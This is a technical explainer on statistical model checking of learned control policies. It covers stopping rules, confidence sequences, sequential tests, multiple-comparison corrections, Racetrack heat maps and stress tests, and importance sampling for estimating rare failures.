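A confidence level describes a procedure that includes the stopping rule, so anyone who reports 95% confidence must take that rule into account. Not everyone accepts that the reason for stopping should matter. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, quote the "stopping rule principle", under which the same data are the same evidence whatever rule ended the experiment. On this view, 29 successes in 29 runs mean the same whether or not the analyst planned 29 runs.

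### Fixing the number or sampling in stages

The simplest remedy is to use the worst-case number of runs, which is 9,701 for Clopper–Pearson at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, and ignore the results until all runs are complete. In tests by Budde and colleagues, only one fully sequential method for an absolute error bound produced no unsound results. They recommend the worst-case number of runs over this method, which nobody has proved sound and which needs even more runs for many values of $p$.

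Two-stage sampling saves runs when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The analyst uses part of $\delta$ to compute a rough interval from a pilot sample, then sizes the main sample for the value in that interval that requires the most runs. Suppose 1,000 pilot runs contain 20 crashes. With $\delta_1 = 0.01$, the interval for the crash probability is about 0.010 to 0.034. Planning for 0.034 with the remaining $\delta_2 = 0.04$ takes about 1,500 new runs, or 2,500 in total. The two error probabilities add up to 0.05, so the overall confidence is 95%. If the pilot suggests a probability near 0.5, the main sample takes about 10,600 runs, and the total is a fifth more than the 9,701 runs that a single stage needs.

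More stages are possible. *Sequential Estimation Methods from Inclusion Principle* (2012) gives stopping rules with a proved guarantee for $s$ planned stages, which requires replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2s/\delta)$. With ten stages, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, one of these rules cannot stop before about 600 runs, so there is no point in checking earlier.

Another approach is to keep checking after every run but use a stricter confidence level each time, chosen so that the overall coverage is $1-\delta$. Budde and colleagues attribute it to Frey and note that computing the right level becomes very hard even for samples of 100 to 1,000 runs.

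### Stopping at a relative error

An error of ±0.01 is too large to be useful for a crash probability of 0.001, so the analyst may prefer a relative bound, such as PyDSMC's default of ±5%. However, PyDSMC's default normal interval shrinks to [0, 0] when no run crashes, and a width of zero satisfies any relative bound, so the check can stop far too early. Estimating a crash probability of 0.001 to within 5% takes about 1.5 million runs. Wu and Kawai similarly warn that relative rules can stop too soon when the observed mean is large compared with the observed variance.

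EBStop, short for empirical Bernstein stopping, is a sound rule for relative error. It requires known limits on the results and uses the observed variance $\hat\sigma^2$. For results between 0 and 1, one version of the underlying interval has the half-width

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(3/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(3/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

EBStop divides $\delta$ among all possible stopping times, so the intervals hold simultaneously. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), by one of the rule's inventors, describes how it uses them. The algorithm keeps a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ on the size of the mean $\mu$ (taken as positive here) and stops once

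$$(1-\varepsilon)\,U \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L .$$

It then returns the midpoint of these two numbers. If $L \le \mu \le U$, the left side is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\mu$ and the right side is at most $(1+\varepsilon)\mu$, so the midpoint is within the permitted relative error. If no run crashes, $L$ stays at 0 and the rule never stops, so the analyst also needs to limit the number of runs.

The second term of the half-width makes EBStop need many runs when results could vary widely, even if they don't. In the PyDSMC experiments, Gros and colleagues used EBStop to estimate returns and run lengths to within 2.5%, which took between 6,000 and 249,000 runs. The undiscounted return for MountainCar averaged 95.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.49, yet EBStop needed 31,000 runs because the return can lie anywhere between −999 and 100. It has to collect enough runs to limit the effect of a rare,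 very low return.

### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$, one after each run, that satisfies

$$P\big(p \in C_n \text{ for every } n\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only for one $n$ chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the coverage still holds if the analyst checks the results after every run and stops for any reason, such as an exhausted budget.

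The simplest construction divides $\delta$ among planned looks. The $i$-th look might get $6\delta/(\pi^2 i^2)$, since these shares add up to $\delta$. If the analyst looks after 1,000 runs and then each time the number of runs doubles, the Okamoto half-width at the fifth look (16,000 runs) is 0.015, compared with 0.011 with a single planned look. Halving the share at each look instead can prevent the half-width from shrinking to zero. With a look every 1,000 runs, it never falls below 0.0186, because the shares shrink too fast. Kueffner and colleagues proved that this happens for any evenly spaced looks with exponentially shrinking shares.

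A better construction works like betting. For each candidate value $q$ of the crash probability, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against $q$ at odds that would be fair if $q$ were true. If $q$ is the true value, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$. The analyst discards every $q$ against which the gambler has made that much. If the gambler starts with no preference among crash probabilities and updates after each run, the wealth after $k$ crashes in $n$ runs is

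$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 u^k(1-u)^{n-k}\,du}{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}} .$$

If none of 1,000 runs crashes, the integral is 1/1,001, and the 95% confidence sequence includes every crash probability $q$ up to 0.0099. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance, is 0.0037. If 20 of the 1,000 runs crash, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.007 to 0.042, compared with 0.012 to 0.031 for Clopper–Pearson.

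Here are the approximate numbers of runs for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at 95% confidence, using the pilot sample described above:

| Method | True probability near 0.02 | True probability near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, fixed in advance | 9,701 | 9,701 |
| Two stages | 2,500 | 11,600 |
| Betting sequence | 3,200 | 40,000 |

Two stages need slightly fewer runs than the betting sequence when crashes are rare, and far fewer when the crash probability is near 0.5. A confidence sequence is worth the extra runs mainly when the analyst doesn't know beforehand when the check will end. Even then, some sequences cannot stop very early. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating game-playing agents, proves that a common type based on the observed variance needs at least $2\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ runs for results between 0 and 1. With the settings in the table, that is 738 runs, even if every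 run has the same result.

Kueffner and colleagues report needing about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art, a method from 2019, but for a different task. They studied MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, where the algorithm must learn the probabilities for each state and action and estimate the goal probability of the best possible policy. Three changes to the 2019 method removed most of the gap: using Clopper–Pearson intervals, dividing $\delta$ more slowly and changing when the algorithm checks its results. The modified version needed about 6 times as many samples as the best method for each model, compared with 50 times for the original. An analyst who simulates a fixed policy has only one probability to estimate, so the factor of 50 does not apply.

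### Testing a threshold

Often the analyst only needs to know whether the crash probability is below some limit, such as 1%. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), from the 1940s, answers this without estimating the probability. No test can reliably distinguish 0.99% from 1.01% with a reasonable number of runs, so the analyst chooses a value on each side of the limit:

- $H_0$: the crash probability is at most $p_0 = 0.005$, and the policy should pass.
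- $H_1$: the crash probability is at least $p_1 = 0.015$, and the policy should fail.

The values in between form the *indifference region*, where the analyst accepts either answer. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted probability of failing a policy under $H_0$, and $\beta$ that of passing one under $H_1$. After $n$ runs with $k$ crashes, the likelihood ratio compares how well the two values explain the results:

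$$\Lambda_n = \frac{p_1^k(1-p_1)^{n-k}}{p_0^k(1-p_0)^{n-k}} .$$

The analyst fails the policy once $\Lambda_n \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, passes it once $\Lambda_n \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise simulates another run. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

In practice, programs add logarithms, as *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes. Each crash adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ to the sum, and each crash-free run adds $\ln(0.985/0.995) \approx -0.0101$. The policy passes when the sum reaches $-\ln 19 \approx -2.944$. If no run crashes, the policy passes after 292 runs, since $2.944/0.0101 \approx 291.5$. Each crash delays passing by about 109 runs, and the policy fails if it crashes three times within the first 37 runs.

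Wald's thresholds are approximate, so the error rates can slightly exceed the intended limits. *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) gives an example with limits of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, where theory guarantees only that the error rates are at most 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated tests, the actual rates were 0.175 and 0.082, both below the intended limits. In the crash example, both error rates are guaranteed to be at most 5.3%. Using 20 and 1/20 as thresholds guarantees at most 5%, but takes 297 crash-free runs instead of 292.

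Wald's formulas also give the approximate behaviour for other crash probabilities:

| True crash probability | Chance of passing | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 292 |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 580 |
| 0.9% | 0.51 | 790 |
| 1.2% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 1.5% | 0.05 | 410 |

A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs about 1,050 runs and passes the policy if at most nine of them crash. The SPRT needs fewer runs on average in every row, though a single test can need more.

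A policy that crashes in 1.2% of runs has a one-in-six chance of passing, even though the original question was about a 1% limit. A pass is evidence against a crash probability of 1.5% or more. If 1% is a strict limit, the analyst should set $p_1 = 0.01$. With $p_0$ still at 0.005, a policy that never crashes then passes after 585 runs.

An interval can answer the same question. If it lies entirely below 1%, the policy passes; if it lies entirely above, the policy fails; and if it contains 1%, the result is inconclusive. With 8 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.3% to 1.6%, so the result is inconclusive. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) classifies tests by what goes wrong when the true probability is close to the limit. Some tests, including the SPRT, give wrong answers too often. Others, including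 intervals from a fixed number of runs, often give no answer. A third group of tests always reach a decision and stay within their error limits, but may need an enormous number of runs.

The interval is more informative because it also applies to limits proposed later. A pass in the SPRT doesn't show whether the crash probability is below 0.1%. The analyst also can't compute an ordinary interval from the SPRT's runs, because the results determined the number of runs. A confidence sequence would be valid, but after 292 crash-free runs the betting sequence gives an upper limit of 2.9%. The SPRT can rule out a crash probability of 1.5% with the same runs because the analyst specified the question in advance.

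Repeating a failed test with new random seeds until the policy passes also invalidates the error limits. If a policy with a crash probability of 1.5% has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 tests.

### Many checks at once

Suppose an analyst estimates a policy's probability of reaching the goal from each of 400 start states, with a 95% interval for each. On average, up to 20 of the intervals will miss the true value. If the intervals are independent and each has a 5% chance of missing, the chance that all 400 are right is $0.95^{400}$, or about one in a billion.

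To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right, the analyst can give each one a share $\delta/400$ of the permitted error. The chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is $\delta$. This *Bonferroni correction* is valid even if the checks depend on each other, for example because they share random seeds. The Okamoto count becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 400/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 48{,}400$$

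runs per state instead of 18,445. The total rises from 7.4 million to 19.4 million runs. With Clopper–Pearson, the count per state rises from 9,701 to about 36,900. The correction grows only with the logarithm of the number of checks, so 4,000 states would need about 59,900 Okamoto runs each. An analyst who can't afford more runs can instead keep 18,445 per state and report ±0.016 instead of ±0.01.

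The correction is needed for claims such as "all these intervals contain the true value", and for picking out a state because of its result. It is unnecessary for a statement about one state that the analyst chose before seeing any results, even if the same program also checked 399 others. It is also unnecessary for the statement "on average, at least 95% of these intervals contain the true value", which is often enough for a map of start states that shows where to look more closely.

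Picking the state with the lowest estimate biases that estimate downward. If the true goal probability is 0.9 in all 400 states and the analyst makes 1,000 runs from each, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.87. Its ordinary 95% interval, roughly 0.85 to 0.89, excludes the true value. Picking the best of many checkpoints similarly biases its estimate upward. The analyst can avoid having to correct for the selection by making fresh runs from the selected state and computing the interval from those alone.

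The claim "every state passes" is a useful exception for threshold tests. It is wrong only if at least one state passes despite having a crash probability of 1.5% or more. Any particular such state passes with probability at most about $\beta$, so the chance of a wrong claim is also at most about $\beta$, however many states there are. Legay and Delahaye state this result for combinations of properties. They also give the smallest individual $\alpha$ as the limit on the chance of the opposite error, failing a good policy, but this can't be right because each additional test is another chance to make that error. With 400 tests at $\alpha = 0.05$, a policy that is safe everywhere could still fail at least one almost every time.

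The analyst therefore only has to correct $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05/400$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a state with no crashes passes after 297 runs, five more than before. Failing a state now takes at least nine crashes instead of three. If no run crashes, checking all 400 states takes about 119,000 runs, compared with millions for the corrected intervals. The analyst can then conclude only that every state's crash probability is below 1.5%, without an estimate for any of them.

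The same reasoning applies to several properties of one policy. Okamoto intervals for three probabilities need about 23,900 runs, instead of 18,445 for one, to hold simultaneously at 95% confidence, and all three can use the same runs. An analyst can give a larger share of $\delta$ to the property that matters most, provided the division is fixed before the first run. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) combines such a division with a confidence sequence for each comparison. All the comparisons then hold simultaneously at every moment, so repeated looks need no further correction.

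## Mapping weak start states and stress-testing the policy

Suppose a car can start in any of 100 cells with equal probability. The policy always reaches the goal from 99 of them and always crashes from the other, so the average probability of reaching the goal is 0.99. In 10,000 runs from random cells, about 100 crash, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the goal probability is roughly 0.988 to 0.992. A second policy that crashes in 1% of runs from every cell gives the same interval. The interval is correct for both policies, but it doesn't show that the first always crashes from one particular cell.

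The analyst can tell the two policies apart by recording the start cell of each run, because under the first policy all the crashes come from one cell. About 100 runs per cell will reveal a cell where every run crashes, but can miss one where crashes are rare. After 100 runs without a crash, the upper limit on a cell's crash probability is still 0.036.

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), for example, draws start states at random and bounds two expected values, one for how often the controller applies the neural network's proposals and one for the extra cost compared with a conventional controller. A small region of bad starts would hardly change either bound. Average training return can hide weak areas in the same way, as Meerkamp (2020) points out in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*.

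### Heat maps of the Racetrack tracks

To draw such a map, Gros and colleagues repeat the check for every cell of the track. They place the car in the cell with velocity 0, estimate its probability of crashing or of reaching the goal to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, and colour the cell by the result.

On the crash maps in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022), the lowest colour class covers crash probabilities below 0.002, and the next covers those below 0.01. Both thresholds are smaller than the error bound, so the difference between the two classes may be sampling error. The simulator also needed fewer runs where the results varied less, so the cells that look almost perfect rest on the fewest runs. A claim about the worst cell on the map also needs the correction for many checks, or fresh runs from that cell.

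For each of the three tracks, Gros and colleagues mapped the crash probability of the network with the highest return in training. On Barto-small, it was mostly below 0.1 but higher in the left turn before the goal. On Barto-big and Ring, they report crash probabilities above 0.5 over significant parts of the track. On all three tracks, the crash probability generally rose with distance from the goal line. This is partly unavoidable, since a longer drive gives the car more chances to slip.

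The published accounts of Barto-big disagree, however. Klauck, who co-wrote the journal study, describes crash probabilities as mostly below 0.1 on Barto-big and above 0.25 over significant parts of Ring. The two accounts of Ring are compatible. Those of Barto-big may refer to different networks, or one of them may be wrong.

Klauck also reports that from many cells in the first half of Barto-big, the car neither crashes nor reaches the goal. These cells look safe on a crash map but bad on a goal map. On Barto-small and Ring, every run ended in a crash or at the goal, so one map was enough. Where the crash and goal probabilities don't add up to 1, the analyst can draw a third map of the remainder to show where the car stops or drives in circles.

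### The stress test with 50% noise

A heat map doesn't show whether a low goal probability is due to the network or to a start that is dangerous under any policy. Gros and colleagues distinguished these causes in a stress test on Barto-big. They took a network trained with a 20% chance that an acceleration fails and, without retraining it, estimated its goal probability from each cell when the chance of failure was 50%. They then used mcsta, the exhaustive checker in the Modest Toolset, to compute the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve from each cell at the same 50% failure chance.

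Let $g$ be the network's goal probability from a cell and $g^*$ the best achievable one. The probability of not reaching the goal then splits into two parts:

$$1-g \;=\; (1-g^*) \;+\; (g^*-g) .$$

A better policy could avoid only the second part. A single policy achieves $g^*$ from every cell, so a developer who aims for these values doesn't have to accept a worse result from one cell to improve another. The exhaustive checker computes $g^*$ without sampling error, so the gap $g^*-g$ is as precise as the estimate of $g$.

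The icy bend from the first section shows the calculation on a small scale. If braking fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best achievable goal probability falls from 0.98 to 0.875:

| Policy | Goal probability, 20% failure | Goal probability, 50% failure | Gap to the best at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake when fast, hold when slow | 0.98 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Hold on the first stretch, brake on the second | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
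| Brake in every state | 0.34 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The first driver loses about 0.1 under stress, all of it because of the road. The second driver fails 25% of the time, and half of those failures are avoidable.

The Racetrack network did not pass, because its probability of reaching the goal matched the best achievable values only near the goal line and was well below them elsewhere. The noise alone can't explain these failures, since the optimal policy does much better from the same cells on the same road.

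In one small area near the start line, the network did slightly better on the more slippery road. Its goal probability rose from below 0.25 to between 0.25 and 0.5. According to Klauck, the network had learned to stop or drive in circles there, and the extra slipping carried the car out. Slipping also helps the driver who always brakes at the icy bend, because the car keeps moving when braking fails.

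On Racetrack, if a policy performs better when noise rises from 20% to 50%, it was not optimal at 20%. A failed acceleration has the same effect as choosing to keep the current velocity. A driver at 20% noise can therefore imitate 50% noise by attempting each intended acceleration with probability 0.625 and otherwise keeping the current velocity, since $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. Anything achievable at 50% noise is thus also achievable at 20%. This argument applies even when the model is too large to check exhaustively.

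### Retraining or relaxing the test

Gros and colleagues write that after a failed stress test, the analyst can either relax the test or reject the network and ask for retraining. Knowing the best achievable goal probability helps the analyst choose. Suppose the requirement at the icy bend with 50% failure is a goal probability of 0.8. The second driver achieves only 0.75, but 0.875 is possible, so retraining makes sense. If the requirement is 0.9, retraining cannot meet it, and the analyst has to lower the requirement, test with less noise, or forbid driving on such roads.

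Even when the requirement is achievable, a particular network may be too small to learn the optimal policy and reach $g^*$. The gap may also mean that the network was already poor at 20% noise, or that it learned a good policy for 20% that doesn't suit 50%. Computing the optimum at both noise levels would distinguish these two cases, but the published comparison gives it only for 50%. In the first case, the developer should look for areas that training neglected, and in the second, they should include more slippery roads in training.

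If nobody can compute the optimum, a second policy can partly replace it as a reference. Klauck also mapped a hand-written controller that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. In large areas its goal probability was only moderately below that of the best networks, but it was clearly worse near the start of Ring and in the first half of Barto-big, where it drove close to the walls. If such a controller reaches the goal more often than the network from some cell, the network's extra failures there are avoidable. If it does worse, as it mostly did here, the comparison doesn't show how far the network is from the optimum.

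### Nonzero velocities

The heat maps cover only starts at rest, but a car is usually moving when it reaches a cell. *TraceVis*, a visualisation tool from 2020, shows crash probabilities by start position and velocity, and which wall segment the car hits. For Barto-small, Klauck and the tool's developers checked the 25 velocities with components between −2 and 2 in each cell, except those that lead straight into a wall. Checking the resulting 5,473 combinations of position and velocity took 17 hours on 25 virtual machines.

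The extra velocities exposed faults that the simpler maps had missed. In one cell just before the last curve of Barto-small, the network was very likely to reach the goal from most start velocities, but from two that did not point directly at a wall, it tended to cut the corner and crash. In a narrow passage elsewhere, a car that started out moving away from the goal could have slowed down and turned on the spot, but the network accelerated into a curve that just missed the wall if no acceleration failed.

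Varying the starting velocity also exposed an error in the model. Some cars that started heading straight for a wall did not crash, and Klauck traced this to a wrong initial value in a modified version of the Racetrack model. The error would not have been visible if every car had started at rest.

### States that the policy rarely visits

A heat map gives every cell the same area, regardless of how often the car goes there. If runs from the usual start enter a region $R$ with probability $P(\text{enter } R)$, the failures that follow contribute

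$$P(\text{enter } R) \times P(\text{fail} \mid \text{enter } R)$$

to the overall failure probability. A region that one run in 1,000 enters can contribute at most 0.001, even if every visit ends in a crash. The analyst may still want to repair it, because a change in the road or the start position can make visits more common.

A map of starts at rest doesn't show the speeds at which cars actually arrive, and the conditional probability depends on those speeds. One remedy is to save states from ordinary runs and start new runs from them. Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, applied DSMC to an archive of previously visited states in simulated robot tasks. This works even when positions and speeds vary continuously and the states can't all be listed. The simulator must be able to restore a saved state, an ability Scherer had to add to the benchmark,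 Safety Gymnasium. An archive collected during training also contains states that only earlier versions of the policy reached, so a check of the finished policy should use states from that policy's own runs.

### Choosing regions and start states

Gros and colleagues treat the heat map as one example of a more general method. The analyst divides the state space into regions and checks one representative state from each. On Racetrack, each region contains all the states with the car in a given cell, and the representative is the state with the car at rest there. They leave open how to divide other state spaces, though they expect physical location to work in many cases.

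One representative is enough only if the states in a region behave alike, and the corner on Barto-small shows that they may not. Drawing several random start states from each region is safer. If 5% of a region's states lead to certain failure, a single random representative misses them with probability 0.95. With 59 random starts and one run from each, the chance of seeing no failure from them is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. If the bad states lead to failure only half the time, it takes 119 starts to bring that chance below 0.05. A good start can also fail through bad luck, so when a run fails, the analyst should repeat it from the same start to check whether failure is typical there.

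Dividing the state space evenly wastes effort on regions where the network's action doesn't change. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead adapts the division to the network, using a method that tries to minimise the total volume of cells in which the network could choose more than one action. A large cell describes the policy without error where the network always chooses the same action, so small cells can be kept for the boundaries between actions. This criterion is incomplete for checking start states, because a network can choose the same action throughout a region and still crash from some states in it while succeeding from others.

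Another approach learns the regions from examples of failure. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) concerns learned functions that mark a set of states as safe. The method samples states, labels each by whether it violates the conditions for such a set, and trains randomised decision trees on the labels. Each tree uses thresholds such as "speed above 3" to split the state space into boxes, and the method draws more samples from the boxes where violations are likely. Computing the violating regions exactly is intractable even for small networks, so the trees only approximate them.

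An analyst could train similar trees on start states, each labelled by whether a run from it failed. The labels would be noisier, since the same start can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Each region would need enough runs to estimate a failure rate, and the final estimate for a suspicious region should come from fresh runs. The 2026 method uses its trees to find violations of a certificate's conditions, not to estimate failure probabilities, so its results don't show how well similar trees would work for DSMC.

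### Looking at runs and network outputs

After finding a weak start on a map, the user can examine the runs from it to see what goes wrong. TraceVis draws these runs above the track, groups them by where they end, and marks each step at which an acceleration failed. In one example from Klauck, a single start produced 17,530 runs, and 2,856 remained after the tool removed duplicates. The user can look at a whole group of crashes or follow one run step by step.

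*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to the network's outputs. Its tool shows the return that the network predicts for each action at any position and velocity the user selects, without needing simulated runs. On a map with 606 free cells, the tool evaluated ten networks at 121 velocities per cell in 3.2 seconds.

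In a study, 20 people who knew reinforcement learning answered multiple-choice questions about the quality and weak regions of a policy, and 84% of their answers were correct. When they had to find regions that had become worse with further training, 95% of their answers were correct. The paper reports no comparison group, so the study doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

These displays can suggest where to simulate but can't replace simulation. Rewards in this version of Racetrack lie between −100 and 100, yet some networks predicted returns below −1,500, which no run could produce.

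Other traffic makes start-state maps much harder to draw, because the state then includes every other car's position. Groß and colleagues argue that location and velocity can still organise many large state spaces. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, call it "very unclear" how to extend the earlier maps to traffic. They therefore start from recorded runs and mark the states in which a collision will happen within three steps unless a car changes its velocity. The tool shows how many such states occurred at each map position and how close the collision was. The user can then separate the crashes the policy could have avoided from those it could not.

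In a study of 68 students, half used the full tool and half used a simpler display of the same kind of runs. The difference between the groups in classifying given situations was not statistically significant. When the students had to find examples of each type themselves, the group with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers, which was significant at the 99% level. The evidence that the tool helps is therefore stronger for finding dangerous situations than for classifying them, and it comes from students rather than the engineers who would use such a tool.

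The display shows counts of dangerous states, not probabilities, so a busy junction can look worse than a quiet one because more runs pass through it. To compare the two, the analyst can divide the number of runs with at least one dangerous state at a junction by the number of runs that reach it. Each run then counts once, and a Clopper–Pearson interval applies to the result.

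## Finding and estimating rare failures

A policy that crashes once in 100,000 runs has an 82% chance of completing 20,000 runs without a crash. A test of that size will therefore probably show no crashes, even though the policy would crash about ten times in a million runs.

An analyst can study rare failures by simulating far more runs, or by making failures more common in the simulation and correcting the result for the change. Searching for failures directly can also show that a policy fails, but rarely how often.

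### Runs without a failure

If the failure probability is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose an analyst will report "the failure probability is below $p_0$" if no run fails. If the true probability is $p_0$ or more, that report is wrong, and the analyst makes it with probability at most $(1-p_0)^n$. Keeping this at or below $\delta$ requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_0)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_0} .$$

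To show with 95% confidence that a policy's failure probability is below $p_0$, the analyst needs about $(\ln 20)/p_0 \approx 3/p_0$ runs without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, that is 29,956 runs. For 1 in a million, it is about 3 million, which takes 35 days on one processor at one second per run. No better formula can reduce these numbers, because a policy with failure probability exactly $p_0$ would pass a shorter test more than 5% of the time.

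In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) put the accident rate of human drivers at about 1.5 per 100 million miles. They calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 200 million miles without an accident to show that its rate is lower.

A safe policy can also fail such a check through bad luck. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 29,956 runs fails. The analyst can instead allow one failure in about 47,400 runs, which gives the same confidence and gives this policy a 92% chance of passing. The analyst has to choose between the two plans before the first run.

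### Absolute and relative error

An error bound of ±0.01 is too wide for estimating rare failures. Suppose two policies fail with probabilities $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$. The Okamoto bound requires 18,445 runs of each policy for ±0.01. In that many runs, the first policy fails about 18 times and the second almost certainly never fails. The resulting intervals, 0 to 0.011 for the first and 0 to 0.01 for the second, each contain both probabilities, so they don't distinguish the two policies.

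The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a more precise estimate from the same runs. It is about 0.0006 to 0.0015 for 18 failures and has an upper limit of 0.0002 for no failures, so the analyst can tell the two policies apart. But that upper limit is still 200 times the second policy's true failure probability.

For rare failures, a more useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by $p$:

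$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

The relative error depends on the number of failures observed, which is $np$ on average. For the estimate to be within 10% of $p$ with 95% confidence, $1.96/\sqrt{np}$ must be at most 0.1, which takes about 384 failures. If $p = 10^{-6}$, that means about 380 million runs, or 12 years at one second per run. This uses the normal approximation, which is accurate with so many failures. Arief and colleagues show that $(1-p)/(p\,\delta\,\varepsilon^2)$ runs are always enough for a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. In this example, that is about 2 billion runs.

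### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by simulating a random process in which the unlucky events that lead to failure are more common. The analyst then weights each run to correct for the change. The policy stays the same.

Let $x$ stand for all the random draws in a run, such as the start state and whether the wheels slip at each step. Let $f(x)$ be their probability in the original simulation and $g(x)$ their probability in the altered one, and let $\varphi(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The *likelihood ratio* $w(x) = f(x)/g(x)$ is the weight of the run. From $n$ runs of the altered simulation, the estimate is

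$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\varphi(x_i) .$$

It is unbiased, meaning that it equals $p$ on average, because

$$E_g[w(x)\varphi(x)] = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,\varphi(x)$$

$$= \sum_x f(x)\,\varphi(x) = p .$$

The proof requires $g(x) > 0$ for every failing run that is possible in the original simulation, because the first sum leaves out any run with $g(x) = 0$.

The driver at the icy bend who brakes whenever the car is fast crashes only after two slips and then a missed bend. If the wheels slip with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, the probability of a crash is $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00005$. The analyst simulates the same driver with a slip probability of 0.5, so one run in eight crashes, and each crash has weight $(0.01/0.5)^2 = 0.0004$. The weighted average is $0.125 \times 0.0004 = 0.00005$, which matches the crash probability above. With 1,000 altered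 runs, the relative error is about 8%. Plain simulation would need about 2.9 million runs to achieve the same error.

Importance sampling works for any network because the policy chooses its actions by the same rule in both simulations, so its choices cancel out of the likelihood ratio. It requires the analyst to know and control the probabilities of the random draws. A formal model allows this, but many Gymnasium programs let the analyst change only the start state or add disturbances from outside.

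Long runs are also a problem because the weights multiply over the steps. On Racetrack, suppose the analyst raises the chance of a failed acceleration from 0.2 to 0.5 in a 20-step run. A run with 4 failed accelerations then has a weight of about 47, and one with 10 has a weight of about 0.012. A few runs with large weights can dominate the result. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, measures this effect and would be only about 21 for 10,000 such runs. One remedy is to raise the failure chance only in dangerous states.

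### When the altered simulation misses a failure

Suppose a policy can fail in two ways, A and B, each with probability $5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the total failure probability is $p = 10^{-5}$. The analyst knows about A and alters the simulation so that A occurs in half of the runs, but the altered simulation never produces B. Each failure of type A has weight $5\times 10^{-6}/0.5 = 10^{-5}$. In 1,000 runs, about 500 fail, and the estimate is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with a relative standard error of 3%. The 95% interval runs from about $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$. The estimate is half the true value, but the analyst cannot tell this from the small standard error.

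If the altered simulation produces B only very rarely, the estimate is unbiased again but still not useful, because no single check comes close to the true value. Suppose B occurs in one altered run in 100 million and has a weight of 500. Nearly every check of 1,000 runs will not include B and will give half the true failure probability. About one check in 100,000 will include B and give an estimate of about 0.5.

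Arief and colleagues warn of "dangerous under-estimation" in systems whose inner workings the analyst cannot study, and note that standard diagnostic checks can miss it. One such check is whether the average of all the weights is close to 1. In the example without B, the expected average is 0.999995, so the check does not detect the omission. It can detect an altered simulation that leaves out a common kind of run, but leaving out rare failures barely changes the average.

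The problem is serious for learned policies because their failures may have no obvious pattern. For example, the two start velocities that led to crashes on Barto-small looked harmless, so someone designing an altered simulation would not have thought to favour them.

A *defensive mixture* prevents extreme weights. The analyst draws each run from the original simulation with probability 0.1, say, and from the altered one otherwise. Then $g(x)$ is at least $0.1 f(x)$, so no weight exceeds 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to check a set of start states. The method first uses a learned model to search the set for regions where failures are likely, then uses the mixture to sample those regions more heavily. Because the weights have a known limit, the method can bound the failure probability with a stated confidence.

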